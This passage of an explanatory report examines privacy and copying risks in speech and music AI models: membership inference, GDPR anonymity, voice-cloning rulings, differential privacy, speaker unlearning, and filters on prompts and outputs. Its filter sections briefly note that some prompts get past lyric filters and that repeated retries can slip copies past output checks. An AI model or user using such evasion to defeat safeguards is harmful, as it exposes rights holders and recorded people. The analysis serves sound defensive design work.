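The hospital should also look for the patients most at risk, because an average can hide them. *Evaluating the vulnerability of end to end automation speech recognition models* ran a membership inference test on a recogniser trained to limit overfitting. The test was right only 52% of the time overall, but for 25.3% of speakers, more than three-quarters of the recordings it flagged were training data. Some speakers could reach that level by chance, particularly if the test used few recordings of each. Still, Cai and colleagues got stronger results on British dialects than on their other dataset, and suggest that distinctive speakers may be easier to detect.

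If 4,990 patients each have a 0.01% chance of being exposed and ten patients with rare accents each have a 20% chance, the average risk is only 0.05%, but we would expect about two of those ten to be exposed.

The harm also varies. An audiobook narrator is barely affected if a recogniser restores a character's name, but a patient could lose a job if it reveals their diagnosis. Wrong answers can also cause harm by attributing a diagnosis to someone who was never in the recording.

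### When European regulators treat a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a recognisable voice. It is harder to decide whether the GDPR also covers a model trained on that voice, because the weights contain no playable recording. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, concluded in its December 2024 *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that a generative model fine-tuned to mimic a particular person's voice is not anonymous, because the model exists to provide that person's data.

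For models with other purposes, regulators decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant chance of extracting personal data directly from the model and an insignificant chance of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators may therefore expect more testing of a public model than of an internal one. The GDPR doesn't apply to operating an anonymous model, as long as that involves no other personal data.

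A low average rate isn't enough, because the condition applies to every person. The opinion doesn't set a numerical limit for "insignificant", and showing that a rate is below a small limit takes many attempts. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 attempts without a copy show only that one patient's rate is probably below 0.3%, and testing all 5,000 patients this way would take five million outputs. A tester could start with rare voices and repeated recordings. Even if the model passed, the EDPB would count the result only as evidence that it resists the attacks tested.

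### Court rulings on cloned voices

Courts have so far said more about imitating a voice than about training on it. In August 2025, a Berlin court ruled for an actor whose voice a YouTube creator had imitated with AI in two videos. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator* identifies the plaintiff as the German voice of Bruce Willis. LG Berlin II (2025) held that the right to one's own voice covers imitation by software just as it covers imitation by a human. It relied on the likelihood that many viewers would think the actor had recorded the commentary, as some of their comments showed. The creator had to pay €4,000, the actor's usual fee for two videos, plus all the legal costs claimed.

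The court added that the GDPR would lead to the same result, since the actor hadn't consented and the creator's commercial interests didn't outweigh the actor's rights. It didn't have to decide whether the software's developer had trained on the actor's recordings, because the claim was only against the creator. Paying the developer was no defence for the creator without the actor's consent.

On 30 September 2026, the Tokyo District Court recognised a right to one's voice for the first time in Japan. The anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda had sued over more than 180 TikTok videos narrated in an AI imitation of his voice (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*). The court found that the videos infringed his publicity rights, but dismissed his demand to delete them because the account had already closed.

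Both cases concerned famous voices that attracted an audience, so they are less relevant to someone whose phone calls are in a training set. Complaints against Netflix may more directly test the use of recordings for training. Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026) reports that the actors began boycotting Netflix over a contract clause that allows AI training on their recordings. In September 2026, their association filed an antitrust complaint and backed separate privacy complaints in Berlin. *Netflix faces German complaints over AI voice training* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Netflix said the complaint "lacked merit".

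### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a trained model. Let D and D′ be training sets that differ only in one person's recordings, and let S be any set of models that training could produce. Training M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 1, adding a person's recordings can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the allowance δ. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees very little, although real attacks may still fail.

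The usual method of differentially private training limits the gradient g of each recording to length C, replacing it with g · min(1, C/‖g‖), and then adds random noise. If the privacy guarantee covers single recordings, it is much weaker for someone with many of them. With 50 recordings, ε can be 50 times as large.

In the speech-disorder study, an attack on leaked network parameters reconstructed a training recording almost perfectly. With differential privacy (ε below 10 and δ = 0.001), the reconstruction didn't resemble the original. Despite this result, the formal guarantee is weak, because a procedure that published each speaker's data with a probability of 0.1% would also satisfy δ = 0.001. With 1,979 speakers, that procedure would expose about two of them.

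Noise can also make large recognisers much less accurate, so Wang and colleagues kept the gradient limit and left out the noise. Exposure fell to about 1, even for recordings that occurred 16 times. The larger model's word error rate rose only from 4.00% to 4.09%, but training took about twice as long. Limiting the average gradient of four recordings at a time avoided the slowdown and lowered the error rate to 3.87%, but it protected frequently repeated recordings less. Neither version provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

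A data holder can also apply differential privacy to recordings before sharing them. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (2026) tested a method that draws on a pool of public donor voices. When the method made one random selection per speaker, attempts to link recordings to their speakers stayed near chance with either 50 or 250 donors. With a new selection for every utterance, the success of these attempts depended much more on the size of the pool. The method addresses the speaker's voice, so the data holder still has to deal with any names spoken in the recordings.

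### Retraining and speaker unlearning

Someone who objects after training may want the developer to delete their recordings, to stop the model imitating them, or both. Retraining without the recordings meets the request for deletion but hardly affects the model's ability to imitate the speaker, as *Do Not Mimic My Voice* found with VoiceBox, a voice-cloning model. The researchers chose ten training speakers to remove, gave each version of the model a sample of their speech, and used speaker embeddings to compare the output with the sample.

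| Version | Similarity, ten removed speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Word errors, removed speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Pushed away from its old outputs | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

The retrained model still imitated the ten removed speakers because it could copy almost any voice from a sample. Teacher-guided unlearning trains the model to ignore samples of their voices. The original model first reads a text without a sample, which produces a random voice. A copy of the model then learns to produce that same speech even when given a removed speaker's sample, while training continues as normal on everyone else. The copy's speech had a similarity score of 0.169 to the removed speakers' voices, about what two different people would score. Listeners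 rated the similarity at 1.28, down from 4.44 for the original model.

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, got much weaker results when they applied this method to another model, F5-TTS. Similarity fell only from 0.657 to 0.510 for the removed speakers, and from 0.678 to 0.549 for others. Their own method, TruS, leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal signals while it generates speech. It finds the direction S, a vector of length 1, in which the objector's signal X differs from the average of 30 other speakers, and replaces X with

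X − 1.2 (X · S) S.

TruS lowered voice similarity to 0.477 without affecting anyone else, and it worked about as well for people who had never been in the training data. That is probably still well above the similarity between two strangers' voices. The operator also has to keep a voice sample or embedding from everyone who objects, and anyone with the weights can run the model without TruS.

### Why a lower similarity score doesn't prove deletion

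The retrained model scored 0.687 although it had never trained on the ten speakers, while the unlearned model scored 0.169 although it had trained on them. The score therefore measures whether a model will imitate a voice from a sample, not whether it retains anything from that person's recordings. A model can also score low because its speech has become unintelligible, as the 47.2% word error rate in the third row suggests.

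*Do Not Mimic My Voice* adds a measure of how random the replacement voices are, since a fixed disguise, such as a constant change of pitch, would be easy to reverse. This measure is useful for checking the disguise, but it doesn't test for retained recordings either. For speech recognisers, *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) measures unlearning by word error rate, including on recordings of the removed speaker. A high error rate for that speaker doesn't show that the model has retained nothing, because it could transcribe someone badly and still fill in a name from one of their recordings.

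To test whether unlearning has removed a speaker's data, a developer can compare the unlearned model with one retrained without that speaker's recordings. The two models should give similar results on membership inference tests and when prompted to continue the speaker's training recordings. The developer should then fine-tune both models briefly on other people's speech and repeat the tests, because further training might undo the unlearning. If the speaker's voice or words return only in the unlearned model, it still contained the data. Retraining a very large model each time a speaker objects is impractical, but a developer can test the unlearning method on a smaller one.

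Unlearning can also create a new privacy problem. If a model clones nearly every voice at about 0.65 but one person's at 0.17, anyone with a sample of that voice can infer that the person asked for removal.

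## Preventing copies and filtering output

Unlearning is meant to repair a model that has already memorized some of its training data. Developers can also act earlier, by cleaning the training data or changing how the model learns from it. Later, they can steer each output away from known recordings or check it before anyone hears it. Steering and checking are easy to add to a finished model, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch them off.

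### Cleaning the training data

Removing repeated recordings is the best-supported remedy for memorization in audio models. It stopped Moshi from reproducing a heavily repeated clip, although Kyutai removed every copy of the clip instead of keeping one.

A famous song usually appears in a training set as many different recordings. Hashes and fingerprints find identical recordings but miss covers, live versions and remixes, so removing repeats should reduce recording-level copies more than composition-level ones. To limit both, a developer could use a version model to group the versions of each song, then draw only one version from each group per pass through the data. A song with 20 versions would then appear 10 times in 10 passes instead of 200, and the model would still learn from several performances. This method is untested, but grouping mistakes would do little harm because they would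 only make some songs appear less often.

Finding repeats in the training data doesn't reduce copying unless the developer removes them. Stable Audio Open's developers used the repeats they found to choose test prompts, and their paper doesn't report removing any.

*Stable Audio Open* describes how its developers removed music that they had no licence to use. An automatic tagger picked out any Freesound recording with at least 30 seconds of music, and a content-detection company then checked those recordings for copyrighted songs. Most of the recordings the company flagged were field recordings with a song playing in the background. For the Free Music Archive, the developers searched a large database of copyrighted music for matching titles and artists, and people reviewed the matches. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, the Freesound recordings for Stable Audio 3, a 2026 successor,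 went through the same kind of screening.

Screening changes whose recordings a model can copy but doesn't make copying less likely, since a model can memorize a licensed song as easily as an unlicensed one. The 30-second rule would also let through a 20-second excerpt of a hit song.

Developers can use a similar method to honour opt-out requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode at the time, explains that the company fingerprinted images whose owners had opted out and used the fingerprints to remove every instance from the training data. The same could work for sound recordings, though if a songwriter opted out, other people's covers of the song would stay in the data.

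### Mixing songs during training

A model has less opportunity to memorize an example if it never receives that example twice. Mixup, a technique from image recognition, makes new examples by blending pairs of old ones. *AudioLDM* (2023), which presents a general text-to-sound model, blends pairs of clips simply to get more training data. Plain blending of two songs usually produces a mess. At 120 beats per minute, a beat falls every 0.5 seconds, and at 100 beats per minute, every 0.6 seconds, so the two drum parts drift apart after the first beat.

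Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MusicLDM*, fixed this by aligning the beats. A beat tracker found the tempo and the first beat of every bar in each of 9,000 training tracks. The training program then blended only tracks with similar tempos and started both on the first beat of a bar. If x₁ and x₂ are the aligned tracks, the new example is

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn so that it falls between 0.35 and 0.65 about two times in three. Both songs are therefore usually easy to hear in the mixture.

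A second version of the method blends the compressed latents of the two tracks instead of their waveforms. The mixture is more likely to sound like plausible music because the decoder is trained to turn latents into music. This version takes more computation because the program has to decode each mixture into audio before using it as a training example.

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 clips with each model, using captions of tracks outside the training set, then used CLAP similarity to find each clip's nearest training track.

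| Training method | Nearest track above 0.90 | Nearest track above 0.95 | Match to the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 43.0% | 4.7% | 0.281 |
| Plain mixing | 39.1% | 2.8% | 0.234 |
| Beat-aligned waveforms | 40.2% | 2.7% | 0.266 |
| Beat-aligned latents | 40.1% | 2.0% | 0.268 |

Latent mixing cut the number of very close matches from 47 to 20, which is unlikely to be chance. Matches at the lower threshold fell from 430 to 401, which could be chance. The match to the caption fell only slightly, and most of the automatic quality measures improved. Plain mixing worsened both the caption match and the quality, which Chen and colleagues attribute to instruments interfering with one another.

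The experiment doesn't show that mixing halves the number of copies, because nobody checked whether any of the 47 clips was a copy, and the MixAudio audit found that CLAP is unreliable for identifying them. The captions came from unseen tracks, which makes the test fair for ordinary use but easy to pass for a model that copies when prompted with training captions. The comparison included MuBERT, a service that assembles tracks from recorded samples. None of its outputs passed 0.95, presumably because its samples came from a different library, so a low score can't show whether a system copied recordings outside the reference set.

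### Anti-memorization guidance

Developers can try to prevent an already trained diffusion model from copying its training data during generation. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* adapts a method from image generation to do this. The method compares the unfinished output with the training data at every step and steers the output away if the two are too similar.

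The method builds on the way these models follow a prompt. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the latent twice, once with the prompt (ε_p) and once without it (ε_u). The sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε_u + 7(ε_p − ε_u).

The factor of 7 makes the output follow the prompt more closely. Anti-memorization guidance then adds these steps:

1. Estimate the finished latent by removing all the noise at once: ĥ₀ = (h_t − σ_t ε̂) / α_t.
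2. Decode ĥ₀ into sound, compute its CLAP embedding, and find the training recording with the nearest embedding. Call the cosine similarity of the two s.
3. If s is above a threshold, which varies between 0.4 and 0.5 over the course of generation, change ε̂.
4. Remove the changed noise estimate from the latent and go on to the next step.

The change to the noise estimate ε̂ has three parts. The first subtracts 6s(ε_p − ε_u) to weaken the prompt, because a very specific prompt can make the model reproduce one recording. The second subtracts a similar term for the caption of the nearest training recording, which moves the output away from that description. The third calculates ∇s, the direction in which a small change to the latent would raise the similarity fastest, and adds a multiple of it to ε̂. The sampler removes whatever ε̂ contains, so it removes some of the resemblance along with the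 noise.

The experiment ran on Stable Audio Open, with the 6,000 training tracks and 60 prompts described earlier.

| Guidance | CLAP similarity | MERT similarity | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Weaker prompt | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Away from the neighbour's caption | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Away from the neighbour's sound | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.14 |

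The third part accounts for nearly all of the drop in CLAP similarity. Adding the other two lowers it by another 0.01 but weakens the match to the prompt by 0.06, so they don't seem worth adding.

The paper's abstract says the method works "without compromising audio fidelity or semantic alignment", but the match to the prompt fell by more than half. The formulas suggest why. If the nearest recording is the one whose caption the user entered, and s is 0.5 or more, the first two parts subtract a combined weight of 6. This reduces the prompt's weight from 7 to 1, so someone who asked for a thunderstorm may get original audio of something else.

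Automatic measures of audio quality mostly improved. One, which compares the MERT embeddings of the outputs with those of the 6,000 tracks, fell from 4.27 to 2.57 (lower is better). Another got slightly worse. These figures are rough because there were so few prompts.

The drop in CLAP similarity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the method uses CLAP for steering and would lower that score even if listeners heard no difference. MERT is a fairer measure because it wasn't used for steering, and MERT similarity fell by less, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. Since CLAP can't match a song to a new version of it, guidance could give a copied melody a new sound, turning a recording-level copy into a composition-level one.

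The threshold of 0.4 to 0.5 also looks low. In the VampNet experiments, random pairs of clips had an average CLAP similarity of 0.513. Different versions of CLAP give different scores, but this threshold probably changes many outputs that copy nothing. A higher one might preserve more of the prompt.

The method requires extra computation. Each output in the experiment took 100 steps, and at every step the program may have to decode the sound and search for the nearest recording. The search takes little computation, since one CLAP embedding for each of Stable Audio Open's 486,492 training recordings would fit in about a gigabyte.

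### Why the two Stable Audio Open tests disagree

The guidance experiment found a clear copy in a model whose makers had reported none. The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference, because only the later test drew them from the densest regions of the data. Both tests used 100 steps and a prompt factor of 7, so the sampling settings don't explain it. The makers also counted only exact copies, so they might have dismissed some of the later test's outputs as ordinary resemblance. Playing the 60 outputs to listeners next to their training tracks would settle most of the disagreement.

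### Checking prompts and outputs

A service can also leave the model alone and check what goes in and what comes out. Each kind of filter catches a different kind of copy:

| Filter | What it checks | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics in the prompt | The user's text | Requests for known lyrics | Instrumental copies, and copies from other prompts |
| Lyrics in the output | A transcript of the singing | Known lyrics, whatever the prompt | A copied tune with new words |
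| Fingerprint | The sound of the output | Recording-level copies | Re-performed copies |
| Version model | Melody and harmony | Re-performed copies | Short hooks and copied drum parts |

A prompt filter is fast and takes little compute, because it compares text with text and can refuse a request before the model generates anything. But it checks only the prompt, and the same prompt may produce a copy once in 176 attempts or never. Modrzejewski and colleagues also note that researchers have shown that some prompts get past lyric filters and still lead the model to reproduce known songs.

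An output filter checks the audio the user would receive. It can run only after the audio has been generated, it has to search a large catalogue, and it can find only songs in that catalogue. For a song generator, I expect a version model to matter more than a fingerprint, since the copies in the Munich case were all re-performed.

If an assistant doesn't need to sing, its developer can simply block all music. OpenAI built filters that block any GPT-4o output containing music, and it told the model not to sing for an early test of the voice mode.

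### The base rate

Copies are rare in ordinary use, so even an accurate filter mostly stops original work. Suppose that a service generates a million clips and 100 of them are copies. A filter with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% catches 90 copies and misses 10. It also stops 0.1% of the other 999,900 clips, or about 1,000. Its precision is

90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%,

so eleven of every twelve clips it stops are not copies.

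An error rate of 0.1% per clip is already hard to achieve because it has to cover the whole search. With a catalogue of 10 million songs, the filter could wrongly match only about one pair in ten billion. At the thresholds from the MixAudio audit, 5% of unseen queries count as matches, so a filter using them would wrongly block about 50,000 clips in a million.

The same filter is far more precise where copies are more common. Suppose that users enter known lyrics for 10,000 clips and that 100 of those are copies. The filter still catches 90 but wrongly stops only about 10, so its precision is 90%. A lyric filter may therefore be more useful for deciding how strictly to check the sound than for blocking clips. The service can run a stricter check when a prompt contains known lyrics and a looser one otherwise.

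If the service responds to a match by quietly generating another clip, a false alarm delays the user by a few seconds, and a thousand extra clips in a million add only 0.1% to the computing bill. But regenerating works badly for a strongly memorized recording. Suppose a prompt produces a copy 98.4% of the time, as Moshi's did, and the filter misses one copy in ten at random. Of every 1,000 attempts, about 98 are copies that pass the filter and 16 are original, so a service that keeps trying until something passes will deliver a copy 86% of the time. The service should give up after a few matches instead.

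Persistent users can also get past a filter by trying repeatedly. If one prompt in 176 produces a copy and the filter catches 90% of copies, a user needs about 1,760 prompts on average to get one past it. The filter slows these users down but doesn't stop them, so a service should also count how often each account triggers a match.

### Licences, covers and quotation

A filter measures similarity, but whether a copy is allowed depends on who has agreed to it. Several agreements since late 2025 have changed who has given permission. Modrzejewski and colleagues list a settlement and licences between Universal Music and the song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music's agreements with Udio and Suno in November. They describe the parties and the planned products but give no terms on fingerprint checks. To evaluate such a term, outsiders would need to know the detector, the catalogue,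 the threshold, and what the service does after a match.

On 9 September 2026, Suno announced version 6 of its model, with Warner, BMG and Believe among its partners, and said it would retire the earlier versions. Retiring them should take whatever they had memorized out of service. Nine days later, Universal and Sony companies sued again over 60,202 recordings, alleging that Suno developed version 6 partly with the earlier models' outputs and signals about which ones users preferred. No court has ruled on this allegation. If it is true, and if some of those outputs copied melodies, version 6 could have learned the melodies from them even if the original recordings were no longer in the training data.

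A licence also rarely covers everything in a song. A record company may license its recording while someone else owns the composition and the session musicians have their own claims. In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal, Atlantic and Warner companies, alleging that they had licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without notifying the union or paying the musicians. A filter that treats every Warner recording as cleared could therefore let through a copy that someone else can object to.

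A version model should flag a cover even if it is licensed, so the service has to check whether its licence allows new versions of that song. Anyone may perform an old work such as a Beethoven sonata, so the filter should allow output that matches only the notes but block a near-exact copy of a pianist's 2020 recording.

Quotation is harder to handle because no list can identify every permitted use in advance. The law in many countries allows some quotation, criticism or parody, and a fingerprint match doesn't show whether ten seconds of a song serve one of those purposes. Users may also upload their own songs to get a new arrangement, and the filter will match the output to the version they already released. A service that blocks output automatically needs a quick way for users to show that they have permission, and a person to judge the other cases.

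### Three ways to filter speech

For speech, a service can block known recordings, block protected voices, or allow only approved voices.

Blocking known recordings works the same way for speech as for music. It can stop a model from replaying a podcast advertisement or a patient's phone call, but it won't detect a new sentence in the patient's voice. The service also needs fingerprints of the recordings it protects.

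Blocking protected voices also covers new sentences in those voices. The service stores a speaker embedding for each protected person and compares every output with all of them, so anyone who isn't on the list gets no protection. As in a search for copied voices, a longer list needs a stricter threshold, which misses more real copies. The filter may also block people whose natural voices are similar to a listed actor's.

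A service that allows only approved voices compares each output with the one voice it is supposed to use, so it can block imitations of anyone else, including people it has no recordings of. This approach is the best choice for an assistant, but it doesn't suit a product that lets users clone their own voices, because every customer's voice would have to be on the approved list.

In testing, OpenAI's GPT-4o occasionally began imitating the user's voice. OpenAI trained the model to keep to preset voices recorded with actors, and added a separate classifier that checks the output as the model speaks and stops it if the voice isn't the chosen one.

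In English, the classifier had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.96, and OpenAI says it caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests. The system card doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 300, the true miss rate could still be up to about 1%.

The precision needs even more caution, because it depends on how many of the test conversations contained a wrong voice. A precision of 0.96 means one false alarm for every 24 correct ones. If half the test conversations contained a wrong voice, the classifier wrongly stopped about 4% of the others. If only one in a hundred did, it wrongly stopped about 0.04%. If the voice goes wrong in one of every 10,000 real conversations, the classifier would cut off about 400 good conversations for each bad one at the 4% rate, and about four at the 0.04% rate.

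OpenAI acknowledges that the system disconnects more conversations than necessary when people don't speak English. Precision for other languages was 0.95, almost the same as for English, so the problem barely showed in the test figures.

### Filtering a live conversation

A song generator can check a finished song before the user hears it, but a voice assistant has to start talking almost at once. GPT-4o replied in 320 milliseconds on average and in as little as 232, while the fingerprint tests described earlier used excerpts of 10 or 15 seconds. Matching clean digital output should take less audio than matching a song playing in a noisy bar, but a third of a second of speech holds only about one word.

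How much the user hears before a filter can act depends on how far ahead the model works. Suppose the filter needs w seconds of audio, the model generates r seconds of speech per second, and playback starts after a delay of d seconds. By the time the filter has enough audio, the user has heard

w/r − d

seconds, or nothing if the result is negative. With w = 10 and d = 0.3, a model that generates five times faster than it speaks will have played 1.7 seconds. One that generates only as fast as it speaks will have played 9.7 seconds, more than half of the 16-second clip that Moshi memorized.

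Newer voice models make it harder to prepare speech in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes models that listen and respond continuously instead of waiting for the user to finish. Such a model may have to change its next word if the user interrupts, so a long stretch of prepared speech could be useless. Custom voices also make it more complicated to keep track of approved voices. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced in September 2026 that developers could use custom voices, and a filter of this kind would need a reference for each one.

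A live filter also makes many decisions in one conversation. If it checks once a second for ten minutes, it makes 600 checks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check and independent errors, the chance of wrongly ending the conversation is

1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 45%.

To keep that chance at 1%, the filter could raise only one false alarm in about 60,000 checks. Real errors cluster, since a voice that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more. Fewer conversations would therefore be affected, but some would fail repeatedly. Requiring several suspicious seconds in a row reduces false alarms but lets the user hear more before the filter acts.

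Whether a filter can decide late depends on the harm. Two seconds of an imitated voice may be unsettling, but they are little use to a fraudster who needs a whole call. A patient's name takes less than a second to say, and cutting the connection afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure. For that kind of leak, cleaning the training data is much safer than filtering.

### The privacy cost of a voice database

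To block protected voices, a service has to collect data about the people it wants to protect. Anyone who obtained the list of speaker embeddings and the network that produced them could search other recordings for those people. Someone whose embedding leaks can't change their voice as they would a password. The list also shows who asked for protection, which could matter to a witness or someone hiding from a former partner. Some methods of speaker unlearning have the same drawback.

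OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices because doing so could threaten privacy and enable surveillance. A system that checks output against a list of protected voices also identifies people by their voices, even if its operator only wants to block copies.

Allowing only approved voices mostly avoids the need to store voice data from people who haven't agreed to it. The service stores embeddings only of actors who agreed to record for it, and it can catch an imitation of a user by checking whether the output matches the actor's voice, without keeping any data on the user's voice. A service that does need a list of protected voices could limit the list to people who ask to join, store their embeddings without names, and delete them on request. However, to join such a list, most people whose calls or interviews are in a training set would have to provide another sample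 of the voice they want to protect.
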